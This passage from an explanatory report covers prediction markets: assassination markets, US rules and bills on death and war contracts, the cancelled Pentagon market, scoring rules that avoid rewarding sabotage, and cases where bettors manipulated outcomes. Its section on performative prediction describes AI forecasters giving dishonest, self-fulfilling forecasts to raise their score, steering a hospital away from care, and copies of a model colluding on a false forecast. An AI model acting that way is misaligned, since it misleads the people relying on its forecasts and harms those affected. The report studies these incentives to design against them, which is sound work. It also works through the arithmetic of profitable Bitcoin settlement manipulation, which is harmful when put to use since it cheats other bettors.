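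All three men were still alive in 2018. Their survival is weak evidence that the mechanism fails, because the site's targets included some of the best-protected people in the world and no stranger could know whether the operator would pay. It could also have a simpler explanation, that very few people are willing to murder a stranger for money.

The second attempt was on Augur, a betting system on the Ethereum blockchain that opened in July 2018 with no central authority that could reject a contract. Soon afterwards someone used it to bet on whether President Donald Trump would survive the year, and several news outlets reported that an assassination market had arrived. Reason found that a single person was behind the bet, apparently as a joke after a discussion on Twitter.

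Augur's design was more worrying than the bet. The foundation that led its development gave up its power to shut down the network that same week, so it could not have removed a serious contract. The remaining safeguard was a rule that let Augur's reporters, the participants who judge outcomes for a fee, declare a contract unethical and therefore invalid, so a killer could not count on being paid. But reporters might disagree, and a bad enough dispute could split Augur into two versions, one of which might tolerate bets on deaths.

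There is no known case of a killing tied to an assassination market. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work partly inspired the Pentagon's cancelled Policy Analysis Market, looked for a precedent in ordinary finance. People had suspected traders of profiting from the September 11 attacks and the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, but Reason quotes Hanson as writing that he knew of "no examples of anyone using financial markets to profit from such sabotage".

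There is now at least one clear attempt. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay if the club's shares fell. A court convicted him of attempted murder the following year. Nobody had set up the options market to reward an attack, and the people who sold him the options did not know his plan. His unusual purchase helped investigators find him, much as Frantz had expected.

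Bettors on the newer prediction markets have threatened a reporter and apparently tampered with a weather sensor in Paris. These acts are far less serious than murder, but they show that some people will break the law to win a bet, and the Dortmund case shows that this willingness can extend to killing.

Bell pleaded guilty in 1997 to obstructing tax officials and using false Social Security numbers, and a jury convicted him in 2001 of stalking federal agents. He went to prison for these crimes, not for writing the essay.

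### What American regulators can already forbid

Congress had addressed assassination contracts before the 2026 Senate bill. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, contains a "special rule" for event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* explains that the law gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission discretion to decide whether such a contract is contrary to the public interest. If the Commission decides that it is, the exchanges it supervises cannot list the contract.

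In 2011 the Commission put this power into a regulation, Rule 40.11. According to the law firm Cahill, the rule banned all five categories outright but defined none of them, and nearly every effort to apply it has led to a dispute. Proskauer's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts* observes that in practice the Commission has used the rule to review contracts case by case.

The June 2026 proposal was meant to settle this with a formal inquiry. Its most important step is the definition of "involves". Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* explains that a contract would involve an activity such as assassination if its settlement depended on an occurrence within that activity. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) adds that contracts on election results and other political events would generally fall outside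 the special rule.

This definition is clear, but it depends on the event that triggers payment, not the acts that could cause it. A contract on whether a minister will leave office settles on a political event, even though a killing could decide the outcome. Exchanges have a separate legal duty to avoid contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, which may cover some of these cases, though it was not written to address murder.

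The Commission approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, under the same title as the proposal. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the press release did not describe the rule's provisions. Gayed's investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) describes a two-step public-interest test that replaces blanket bans. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which means February 2027 at the earliest. If Gayed's description is right, the regulation on assassination contracts will become more carefully reasoned but, at least as written, less absolute.

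### The DEATH BETS Act

Some senators did not want to leave the matter to the Commission's judgement. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the DEATH BETS Act in March 2026. His office's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Legislation to Explicitly Ban Death and War Prediction Contracts* (2026) argued that the Commission, which was about to rewrite its own rules, could no longer be trusted with this discretion. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on November 19. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it was the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber.

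The version that passed covers two kinds of contract, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026):

- **Contracts that name the activity:** any contract that expressly references terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations, or a similar activity that the Commission adds by rule.
- **Contracts that depend on a death:** any contract that, when an exchange lists it, is reasonably expected to resolve principally on the death of an individual.

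Exchanges could not list these contracts and clearing houses could not process them. No finding about the public interest would be necessary.

This is narrower than what Schiff proposed in March. His office said then that the bill would cover any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" these subjects, including contracts that closely correlate with a death. The words "expressly" and "principally" leave exchanges more room. The Senate also added a clause that leaves the law on other event contracts, such as those on sports, unchanged, as Schiff's Republican cosponsor John Curtis explained in a statement in the Standard-Examiner's *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026).

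The bill's biggest limit is that it binds only entities registered with the CFTC. It does not cover unregistered offshore exchanges or protocols like Augur, which has no company behind it to register. The bill also creates no new criminal penalties or fines and relies on the Commission's existing powers, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США підтримав заборону ставок на війни, теракти та смерті* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

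On the Senate floor, Schiff pointed to bets on whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode, whether Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela and whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The bill would not have stopped offshore exchanges from offering these bets, and his office had said in March that such exchanges were offering all three.

The ban would still do some good, because registered exchanges attract enough money to absorb large bets. But it applies mainly to exchanges that check their customers' identities, where a person planning a murder for profit would be easiest to catch and so would be foolish to bet.

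A separate proposal, the BETS OFF Act, targets the offshore venues. According to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, its Senate sponsor, it would cut off payments to illegal platforms and impose criminal penalties on people in the United States who promote or run them. It would also ban bets on government actions and on any event whose outcome an individual knows or controls. Banning bets on outcomes that someone knows or controls addresses the incentive problem much more directly than banning a list of grim subjects, but it is very broad. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

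The DEATH BETS Act still needs to pass the House and receive the president's signature. CoinLab's *US Senate passes bill banning prediction bets on death and war* (2026) found no House schedule for it the day after the Senate vote. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A bet on a leader's exit that excluded his death

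Kalshi, which is registered with the CFTC, ran a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" of Iran. Traders had exchanged $54 million on the contract by the time Kalshi paused it. Khamenei was in his eighties and his predecessor had held the post until he died, so death was one of the most likely ways for Khamenei to leave.

When Khamenei was killed in 2026, Kalshi declined to pay the traders who had bet on his leaving office, and they were furious. Under Kalshi's rules, death did not count as leaving. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote in February, "We don't list markets directly tied to death."

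Nothing suggests that any trader had a part in the killing. But the dispute shows that some traders thought their contract would pay if Khamenei died. The incentive to kill depends on what a person expects to receive, and a clause does not change that expectation if the person has not read it or does not believe it.

Even a clause that everybody has read does not make a death irrelevant. Imagine a contract that pays a dollar if a leader leaves office this year, currently trading at 40 cents. An exchange has to do something with the money if the leader dies, and each option favours somebody:

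| If the leader dies, the exchange... | Who is better off because of the death |
|---|---|
| pays those who bet on leaving | They gain 60 cents a contract |
| pays those who bet on staying | They gain 40 cents a contract |
| refunds what everyone paid | Anyone who was losing; a buyer at 70 cents recovers 30 |
| pays the last price before the death | Nobody at that moment, but early buyers keep any rise that came before it |

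The last option is the best of these, but someone who knows that an attack is coming can still profit by buying at 40 cents if the price rises to 80 as other people begin to notice the preparations.

The proposed laws would treat such a contract differently. Under the Senate bill, an exchange could argue that a contract that excludes death does not resolve "principally" on death, and the words "out as Supreme Leader" do not expressly mention war or assassination. The March version, which included contracts that closely correlate with death, would have been more likely to cover it. Under the June proposal, the exchange could say that settlement depended on a change of office, which is a political event. The BETS OFF Act would ban the contract regardless. Its sponsors cite the contract as an example in the Office of Representative Yassamin Ansari's *BETS OFF Act* summary because, they say,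 the question concerns a government action.

So the clause that angered Kalshi's customers might also keep the contract legal. A law could prevent this by covering every contract that a death would affect, but it would then cover most election contracts.

### Do markets in war inform the public?

The platforms say that a ban would deprive the public of useful information. In March 2026, Shayne Coplan, the chief executive of Polymarket, called markets on conflicts a "complicated question" but defended them for providing such information. According to a 2006 analysis published by the CIA, which Reason quotes, prediction markets had an "impressive" record and could improve estimates of long-term threats. Someone deciding whether to leave a town near the front might well prefer a market price to a government's reassurances.

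Murphy's office says that several users placed huge bets hours before the first US strikes on Iran and before the capture of Maduro, and made hundreds of thousands of dollars. One Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 on Maduro's removal. If these bettors were insiders, their bets made the price more accurate by leaking military secrets to anyone watching the market, including the other side.

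The argument from information is also much stronger for wars than for assassinations, because whether a town falls depends on the decisions of thousands of people, and many others need to plan for it. A single bettor can decide the date of one person's death, and hardly anyone needs a forecast of it, so banning contracts on deaths deprives the public of very little useful information.

Contracts on the timing of an attack fall in between, because a few officials may be able to change the date. According to Mike Levin, Schiff's House counterpart, people wagered more than half a billion dollars on when the United States would strike Iran. An official with a say in that decision might be able to determine the outcome of the bet, as a pitcher can when people bet on his next pitch, which the CFTC does not want them to do.

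## The cancelled terrorism futures market and payment rules that do not reward harm

The Pentagon tried to set up its own market on conflict in the Middle East more than twenty years before people bet on when the United States would strike Iran. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. One resulting project was the Policy Analysis Market, which the press called "terrorism futures". The department cancelled it in July 2003, before it opened.

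### What the market would have traded

The economist Robin Hanson helped design the market for Net Exchange, the company building it. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders would have made quarterly forecasts of military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in each of eight countries. Reason listed them in July 2003 as Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives the growth of Egypt's non-oil output as one possible question. Other contracts would have covered world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism.

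The designers cared most about combinations of these questions. For example, they wanted traders to estimate how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how that would affect oil prices.

A market with many questions needs a lot of trading. In an early trial, a dozen students trading with real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days. Net Exchange then turned to an automated market maker, software that always offers a price. The software loses money to traders on average. The team had budgeted $50,000 for those losses, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

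### How the project ended

Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, put examples on a sample screen on the project's website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On July 28, 2003, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference about the examples and called the project a federal betting parlour on atrocities (Wyden and Dorgan, 2003, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*). Wyden asked why terrorists would not place bets to mislead the authorities or to raise money for more attacks. He also said that the two senators were relying only on the website.

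The defence secretary announced the cancellation the next morning. Hanson writes that in the meantime nobody from Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could drop the offending parts.

The senators thought the market was larger and closer to opening than Hanson did. Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate that trading would begin on October 1 and that the organisers hoped for 10,000 traders. Hanson says the plan was to start in September with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to admit the public in January.

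In explaining the cancellation, DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) asked whether adversaries could manipulate the market, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used it to prevent attacks. It did not mention an incentive to commit attacks. The question about continued trading is a good one, because people with the most useful information would lose money by revealing it. If a trader correctly foresees an attack and bids up the price, and the police notice and stop the attack, the trader loses the bet.

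### Hanson's defence

Hanson's main reply was that the senators had the facts wrong, because nobody planned to let people bet on individual attacks. Polk said the same in the Financial Times article *All bets are off at the Pentagon* (Harford, 2003), calling the idea of predicting a particular attack with this market "absurd".

They seem to be right about the contracts they planned, but the senators' mistake was understandable. The website did show an assassination. In May 2003 DARPA had also described FutureMAP, the wider programme, to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel. Even the cancellation notice called it a project to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

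How much an attacker could earn from a contract depends heavily on whether it specifies the place or time of the attack. Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones* (2003) pointed out that the world has hundreds of thousands of possible targets, each very unlikely to be hit, so a small bet on an obscure one could pay a lot without attracting attention. At odds of 10,000 to 1, a $10 bet wins $100,000. Bell's prize for predicting the date of a death also relied on long odds. A contract on a region's total casualties over three months would pay far less, because some casualties are likely anyway.

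Hanson and Polk also argued that the stakes were too small to interest a terrorist. A $30 bet at 5 cents a contract returns $600, which wouldn't pay for much of an attack. Someone might open many accounts, since registration, according to the senators, required only a user name and money. But a person willing to commit an attack for profit could already make far more by trading oil or shares, so I find this part of the defence convincing for the pilot.

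The argument that the stakes are too small to tempt a saboteur is less convincing for a market that succeeds and grows. Harford observes that thin markets are unlikely to attract informed speculators, because there is little money to be made. Stakes too small to tempt a saboteur may therefore also be too small to tempt someone with valuable information. Some evidence suggests that small stakes can be enough, at least among colleagues. Hewlett-Packard's internal markets had fewer than two dozen active traders and contracts that paid $1, and they predicted sales better than the company's official forecasts.

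Hanson later defended the kind of market that the senators had accused him of planning. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005) describes a paper in which he argued that markets might have some value in predicting specific features of attacks. He acknowledges the bad incentive in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, where he says that rewarding people for having information "also rewards them for creating information about the world by changing the world". He considers this a problem for every institution that pays for information, including journalism, and thinks it is more visible in markets because they are better at turning money into effort.

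### Paying for an honest forecast

It is possible to pay for information without rewarding harm, although Hanson is right about ordinary bets. This is easier to see with one forecaster who gives one probability than with a market. When Hewlett-Packard had trouble getting busy employees to trade, it tried something close to this, asking them for probabilities in a one-off survey and later rewarding them for accuracy.

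The formula for such a reward is called a scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if they always expect to earn less by doing so. The quadratic rule, which is strictly proper, counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and pays the forecaster 1 minus the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 0.6 then earns 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

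If the true risk is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected payment is:

1 − p + p² − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero if the forecaster is honest and reduces the expected payment otherwise, so an honest report earns the most on average. An honest forecaster expects to be paid 1 − p + p².

This is fine as long as the forecaster cannot change p, the risk of harm. If p is 0.6, an honest forecaster expects to earn 0.76. If the forecaster secretly raises p to 0.9 and honestly reports that, the expected payment rises to 0.91. A forecaster who always reports honestly can therefore expect to earn more by making the harm more likely.

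The quadratic rule rewards certainty. The expected payment is lowest when the risk is 50% and rises towards either extreme, so cutting the risk from 60% to 10% would also raise the expected payment to 0.91. Sabotage lowers the expected payment if it makes an unlikely event more likely but leaves the outcome less certain than before. The employee who could raise the chance of a late launch from 5% to 80% would reduce the expected payment from 0.95 to 0.84 by doing so, whereas the same sabotage was worth $7,500 to someone holding event contracts.

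No strictly proper scoring rule can make a forecaster indifferent to the risk. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, restate the theorem that under any such rule, an honest forecaster's expected payment is a strictly convex function of the probabilities. With two outcomes, the graph of expected payment against risk therefore bends upwards throughout and can't be flat. But it can slope downwards all the way, so that a higher risk always means a lower expected payment.

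### A bonus when the harm does not happen

The simplest way to tilt the curve is to pay the forecaster one extra unit if the event does not happen. The chance of collecting this bonus is 1 − p, so an honest forecaster now expects:

(1 − p + p²) + (1 − p) = 2 − 2p + p²

The expected payment is 1.16 at a risk of 0.6 and 1.01 at a risk of 0.9, so a forecaster who raises the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 by sabotage now loses 0.15. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report still earns the highest expected payment.

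One unit is the smallest bonus that removes the reward for increasing the risk at every level of risk. With a bonus of b, a small increase in the risk p changes the expected payment at a rate of 2p − 1 − b. When p is close to 1, this rate is negative only if b is at least 1. A smaller bonus would leave some reward for turning a very likely disaster into a certain one.

The bonus also rewards the forecaster for preventing the harm, which is presumably what the organiser wants. Lowering the risk from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the expected payment from 1.16 to 1.49.

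The disadvantage is that the bonus raises the cost of an honest forecast, from 0.95 to 1.90 when the risk is 5%. The organiser could instead charge a penalty of one unit if the event happens, which gives the same incentives. But a forecaster who had correctly warned of a likely disaster would then earn nothing or owe money when it struck, and few people would agree to that.

All this assumes that the organiser knows which outcome is harmful, and that the forecaster cares only about the expected payment under this rule.

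### Why every possible saboteur needs a bonus

Doubling the cost of one forecast is affordable. The trouble starts when many people can cause the harm.

A market maker like the one in Alice and Bob's voting game can collect information from many people cheaply, because it pays each trader only for improving on the previous price. If the price starts at 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the total payment can never exceed 0.25, however many people trade.

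Suppose ten employees trade in such a market on whether a product launch will fail. The price is 0.6, which matches the true risk. One employee secretly raises the risk to 0.9, moves the price to match, and expects to earn 0.3², or 0.09. An honest colleague who leaves the price alone earns nothing.

The firm might try to prevent this by splitting a one-unit bonus equally among the ten if the launch succeeds, so that each receives 0.1. The saboteur reduces the chance of success by 0.3 and so loses only 0.03 of expected bonus, which leaves a profit of 0.06. The other nine also lose 0.03 each, but that doesn't affect the saboteur's decision. If each employee instead has a full unit at stake, the saboteur loses 0.30 to gain 0.09.

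Since any of the ten could be the saboteur, the firm must offer all ten the full bonus. The most it might have to pay rises from 0.25 to more than 10, and grows in proportion to the number of employees.

This calculation covers only one kind of bonus. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) proves a worst-case result for all mechanisms that give nobody a reason to make the outcome worse for the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. In the worst case, any such mechanism with n agents requires the principal to pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection.

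In their basic model, Shi and colleagues assume that the principal's preferences are known and place no limits on the agents' actions. They then allow for uncertain preferences and limited actions, and find a similar overpayment. The result is for the worst case, so a particular firm might be able to pay less. It also applies only to removing the incentive completely, which is often unnecessary because a small enough gain fails the participation condition. Hanson's small stakes relied on this, and they cost much less than bonuses.

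The bonuses would be very expensive in an open market. A $30 bonus for each of the 10,000 traders that Dorgan mentioned would come to $300,000 on a single question, six times the Policy Analysis Market's whole budget for trading losses. Anyone could also collect the bonus twice by opening two accounts.

### When the traders decide the outcome together

A bonus changes what each person gains from acting, but the organiser may also want to know whether the price still carries any information. Chakraborty and Das examined this in the voting game, where Alice stops at 0.75 so that Bob will profit from joining her. Changing to another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem, since Alice stops at 0.8 under a logarithmic rule and at about 0.73 under a spherical one.

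In these collusive cases, Alice's price is a constant that anyone could have calculated in advance. It shows which way she thinks Bob's information points, but not how confident she is. If Bob then trades, he moves the price to match the result exactly, because his vote and hers have settled it. He votes this way regardless of his own information. Judged by its record, the market would look perfectly accurate, even though it determined what the voters did instead of reflecting what they knew.

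The price becomes informative again when Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose Alice thinks it 75% likely that Bob's information favours yes, and there is a 97% chance that he will not trade and will vote according to that information. She then moves the price to about 0.86, which is her honest estimate of the payout, and anyone who knows the 97% figure can work out her beliefs from the price.

Chakraborty and Das assume that traders care only about their market profits, and that anyone who votes but doesn't trade will vote honestly. They deliberately leave out large elections.

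### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can sometimes cause harm by itself, whereas in the cases discussed so far the forecaster also had to do something else. Oesterheld and colleagues study this because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only answer questions, on the theory that they would be safer than systems that act. Such a system can still influence the world if people respond to its answers.

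Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula for how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the probability of a run once readers have seen them. The researchers call these forecasts fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty.

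The quadratic rule pays an average of 0.91 for an honest forecast of 10%, 0.76 for one of 60% and 0.91 for one of 90%. A forecaster that cares only about its score therefore has no preference between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail, as long as the two results are equally predictable.

The forecaster can earn even more by lying. If it announces that a run is certain, the actual chance of a run becomes 94.6%, and its expected payment is 0.946, the highest available under this formula. This false forecast is also the one most likely to ruin the bank.

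Adding the one-unit bonus for no run removes the forecaster's incentive to ruin the bank, but not the incentive to lie. The forecaster now earns the most by reporting about a 2% chance of a run, when the actual chance would be about 8%. In this case the lie is small and calms depositors, so it is harmless unless it misleads a regulator who relies on the 2%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond banks and the quadratic rule. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the best-paid one, and under fairly mild conditions the best-paid forecast is almost never exactly honest. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, the designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule,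 errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

These results assume a forecaster that knows how people will respond and chooses whatever report scores best. Training a model to predict past events does not directly reward it for influencing future ones. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways a model could come to behave like such a forecaster. For example, the model might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or developers might keep the models that score well and discard the rest.

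### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster earns the most by predicting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not trigger extra care. The patient then probably dies, and the forecast is only 20 percentage points below the true risk.

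The hospital could instead ask for a forecast for each treatment before choosing one. Neither forecast can change the result it describes, because each assumes a particular choice. But the forecaster can still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.91 on average when the risk of death is 90% and only 0.84 when it is 20%, because death is more certain in the first case than survival is in the second. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that extra care would make things worse. The hospital then doesn't give the extra care, so the claim is never tested.

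Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can fix this with a single forecaster if the hospital always picks the option that looks best. Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

Suppose forecaster A says that the risk with extra care is 95%, and forecaster B truthfully says 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment, so it gives the extra care. A's forecast is off by 0.75, so A earns 0.56 less than B. If both had falsely said 95%, the hospital would have withheld the extra care and both would have earned zero, but either could have gained 0.56 by telling the truth.

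A also gains nothing from steering the hospital towards a more predictable patient, because an easier forecast is easier for B too. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own, the decision-maker chooses the option it would have preferred if it had known the truth. Any symmetric rule that achieves this must have the same zero-sum form, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

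Hudson also tested the idea by training small neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions, in a simulation designed to reward them for influencing the user's choice. Without the zero-sum rule, the models became better at predicting the results of whichever action the user took, but much worse at predicting the results of the actions in general. The user's results also stopped improving. With the rule, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. The rule also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

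The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. This is a serious limitation for the cases in this report, because a saboteur knows something the others don't. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the risk of a failed launch is 0.6. One secretly raises the risk to 0.9 and reports 0.9, while the other still reports 0.6. The saboteur's expected score is 0.91 and the honest forecaster's is 0.82, so the saboteur's expected gain is 0.09, exactly what the saboteur earned in the market. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering a decision, but not the reward for sabotage that the other forecasters don't know about.

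It also does not stop forecasters that have a goal other than a high score. Two copies of one model that both prefer a certain outcome can submit the same dishonest forecast and earn zero each, the same as if both had been honest.

### Bets placed somewhere else

These rules control only the money that the organiser pays out. The employee who holds 10,000 contracts on a late launch would still gain from sabotage if those contracts were on a public exchange. To cancel that gain, the firm would have to promise the employee a bonus of $10,000, the full amount the contracts could pay, for launching on time. It would have to promise a matching bonus to everyone else with such a bet, without knowing who they are or how much they have staked.

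People who never take part in the forecasting scheme are even harder to deter, because they don't receive its bonuses. In the Cato interview, the host, Ryan Bourne, mentions a possible market on flight delays and points out that a passenger who had bet on a delay could slow down boarding. An airline could pay every passenger for an on-time departure, but any of them might stand to win more from a late one.

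## Bettors who changed the result they had bet on

Outcome manipulation means changing an event, or the reading of it, to win a bet on it. In 2026, some bettors apparently did this in cases involving a thermometer, a journalist and the price of Bitcoin. Nobody is known to have slowed down boarding to win a bet on a flight delay. Only the Bitcoin case has enough data to measure how often the manipulation happened and how much money it moved.

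### A thermometer at a Paris airport

Polymarket lets people bet on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. In the spring of 2026 it settled these contracts using readings from a weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6 and April 15 the readings jumped, and long-shot bets on a warmer day paid out.

Météo-France complained to the police, citing physical findings at the sensor as well as its data. The physical findings matter because a strange reading alone could come from a fault, but they don't show who tampered with the sensor or how. A story that somebody had warmed it with a hairdryer spread quickly online but remains unverified. Betting seems the likely motive for any tampering, but no arrest or charge is publicly known, and no public evidence proves that the winning bettors touched the sensor.

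A daily maximum temperature is a bad choice for settling a bet, because one false reading can raise it and later readings can't correct it. If a station reports every half hour and somebody makes one of its 48 readings 4 degrees too high, the day's average rises by less than a tenth of a degree, but the maximum can rise by the full 4. If contracts that pay $1 on the higher temperature cost 2 cents each, a $500 bet would pay $25,000.

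In July 2026 France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026). The regulator said it was worried that users could lose a lot of money and that some bets could be manipulated (Pravda, *Francúzsko nariadilo zablokovať prístup k platforme Polymarket*, 2026). These concerns are general, so the order was not necessarily a response to the sensor. Polymarket has filed a petition against the order (Dawson, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*, 2026).

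### A reporter whose article decided a bet

In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. More than $14 million in Polymarket bets depended on his report, because the contract was on whether Iran had struck Israel that day and did not count intercepted missiles. Bettors who stood to lose wanted him to write that the object was debris from an interception. He refused, and some of them threatened to kill him.

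People Fabian had never met had given him the last of the four roles in an incentive pool, deciding whether the outcome occurred. He had never agreed to judge a bet, and until they contacted him, he did not know he was contributing to the settlement.

The bettors did not need an agreement either, because each would have gained from a corrected article and so had a reason to write to him. Ten threats sent separately by ten people look much like an organised campaign to the person who receives them.

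### Why the settlement source is the cheaper target

A bettor gets paid when the settlement source reports the result they bet on, whether or not the event happened. In the participation condition, the payment W is the same whether the bettor changes the event or only the report of it, but C, the cost of acting, can be much lower for the report. A bettor who can't warm Paris by 4 degrees can still warm a thermometer with little effort, and a Polymarket bettor who can't control where a missile lands can still email a journalist.

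The CFTC's proposed test for sports contracts, whether one person can decide the event, leaves a gap when applied to weather contracts. No one can decide the weather, but anyone who can reach a weather station's sensor can decide the reading. An exchange therefore has to apply the test both to the event and to the person or instrument that reports it.

A contract is harder to manipulate if it settles on several sources. If it uses the middle reading of three weather stations, for example, a saboteur has to tamper with at least two of them. News reports are harder to protect in this way, because several outlets may be repeating the same correspondent. Some contracts settle by a vote instead, and people can try to bribe the voters.

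The people who run a settlement source may also be tempted to bet and then change the result. A technician who maintains the sensor, or a reporter who knows that an article will settle a contract, could do this without threatening anyone.

### A new bet on Bitcoin every five minutes

When a contract settles on a market price, the event being bet on and the measurement that settles the bet are almost the same thing, and anyone with enough money can change both by trading. The most extreme example is the five-minute Polymarket contract on Bitcoin that Dai and colleagues studied. Trading began on February 12, 2026, and a new round starts every five minutes, day and night.

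Until August 2026, the contract compared only two price readings, one at the start of the round and one at the end. They came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader could influence the readings by pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange, because traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges would soon spread the change to the others. In a sample of 5,553 rounds, the Binance price finished on the winning side 85% of the time. In the other rounds, the price had barely moved.

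A manipulator can change the result of a five-minute round by moving Bitcoin's price slightly in the last few seconds, because the price typically changed by only 0.066% over a round, or $66 on a coin worth $100,000. This doesn't require outweighing the whole round's trading in Bitcoin, which is a much bigger market than the betting market. In a typical round, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket.

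A trader holds 8,800 contracts that pay if Bitcoin ends a round above its starting price. If the price is slightly too low with ten seconds left, she could buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin to push it up, collect on her contracts and then sell the Bitcoin. The contract and purchase figures in this example are averages from the rounds that Dai and colleagues suspect were manipulated, although the contracts in those rounds belonged to a group of accounts, not one person.

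The trader gets nearly all of the $1.7 million back when she sells. If she sells for 0.05% less than she paid, she loses $850. Fees of 0.05% on each trade would cost her another $1,700. If the push raises her chance of winning from 1% to 34%, her contracts are worth $2,904 more on average, so she comes out about $350 ahead, not counting any expected punishment. A trader who pays higher fees or holds fewer contracts would lose money.

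### Who pays when a push is expected

In Dai and colleagues' model, a manipulator's attempt to push up the price works less well when dealers expect it. Dealers who sell Bitcoin normally raise their price when somebody buys, in case the buyer knows something. If they expect manipulators to buy at the end of a round, they learn less from late buying and raise the price less. A push then costs less but is also less effective, so the manipulator does best by entering only some rounds. She also pushes only when the price has moved against her, since otherwise she is already winning.

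This hurts people unconnected to the manipulator who bet on a rise. If the price falls early in the round, they need late buying to bring it back, and late buying has become less effective. In the model's numerical example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays only 47% of the time. Ordinary bettors depend on someone else to make the late purchase, which the manipulator can make herself.

Ordinary bettors cannot see this cost in the prices they are offered. In the basic version of the model, the dealer on the betting market buys and sells at the same price, and Bitcoin becomes easier to trade. The usual measures of market health therefore improve even though customers get a worse deal.

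### Looking for a push in the last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance during the contract's first 56 days with trading during 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of its short-term Bitcoin contracts. They divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second slices, measured the order flow in each slice (the difference between buying and selling), and compared the last slice with the first 25.

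In 2025, the last ten seconds of a round were similar to the rest of it. After the launch, order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than in 2025. Price movements were 15% larger on the same comparison.

Something else might have changed on Binance around the same time, so the differences between rounds are better evidence than the timing of the launch. Pushing the price is worth most when the result is still open. In about 6% of rounds, the contract was between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, and the jump in order flow in those rounds was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

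Every third five-minute round ends at the same moment as one of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, so a trader who moves the price can win two bets at once. In the 11 rounds where both contracts were close to even just before the end, the jump in order flow was about 48 times as large as in rounds where only the five-minute contract was ending and its result was no longer close. The sample is tiny, but the difference is what one would expect if people were responding to a larger prize.

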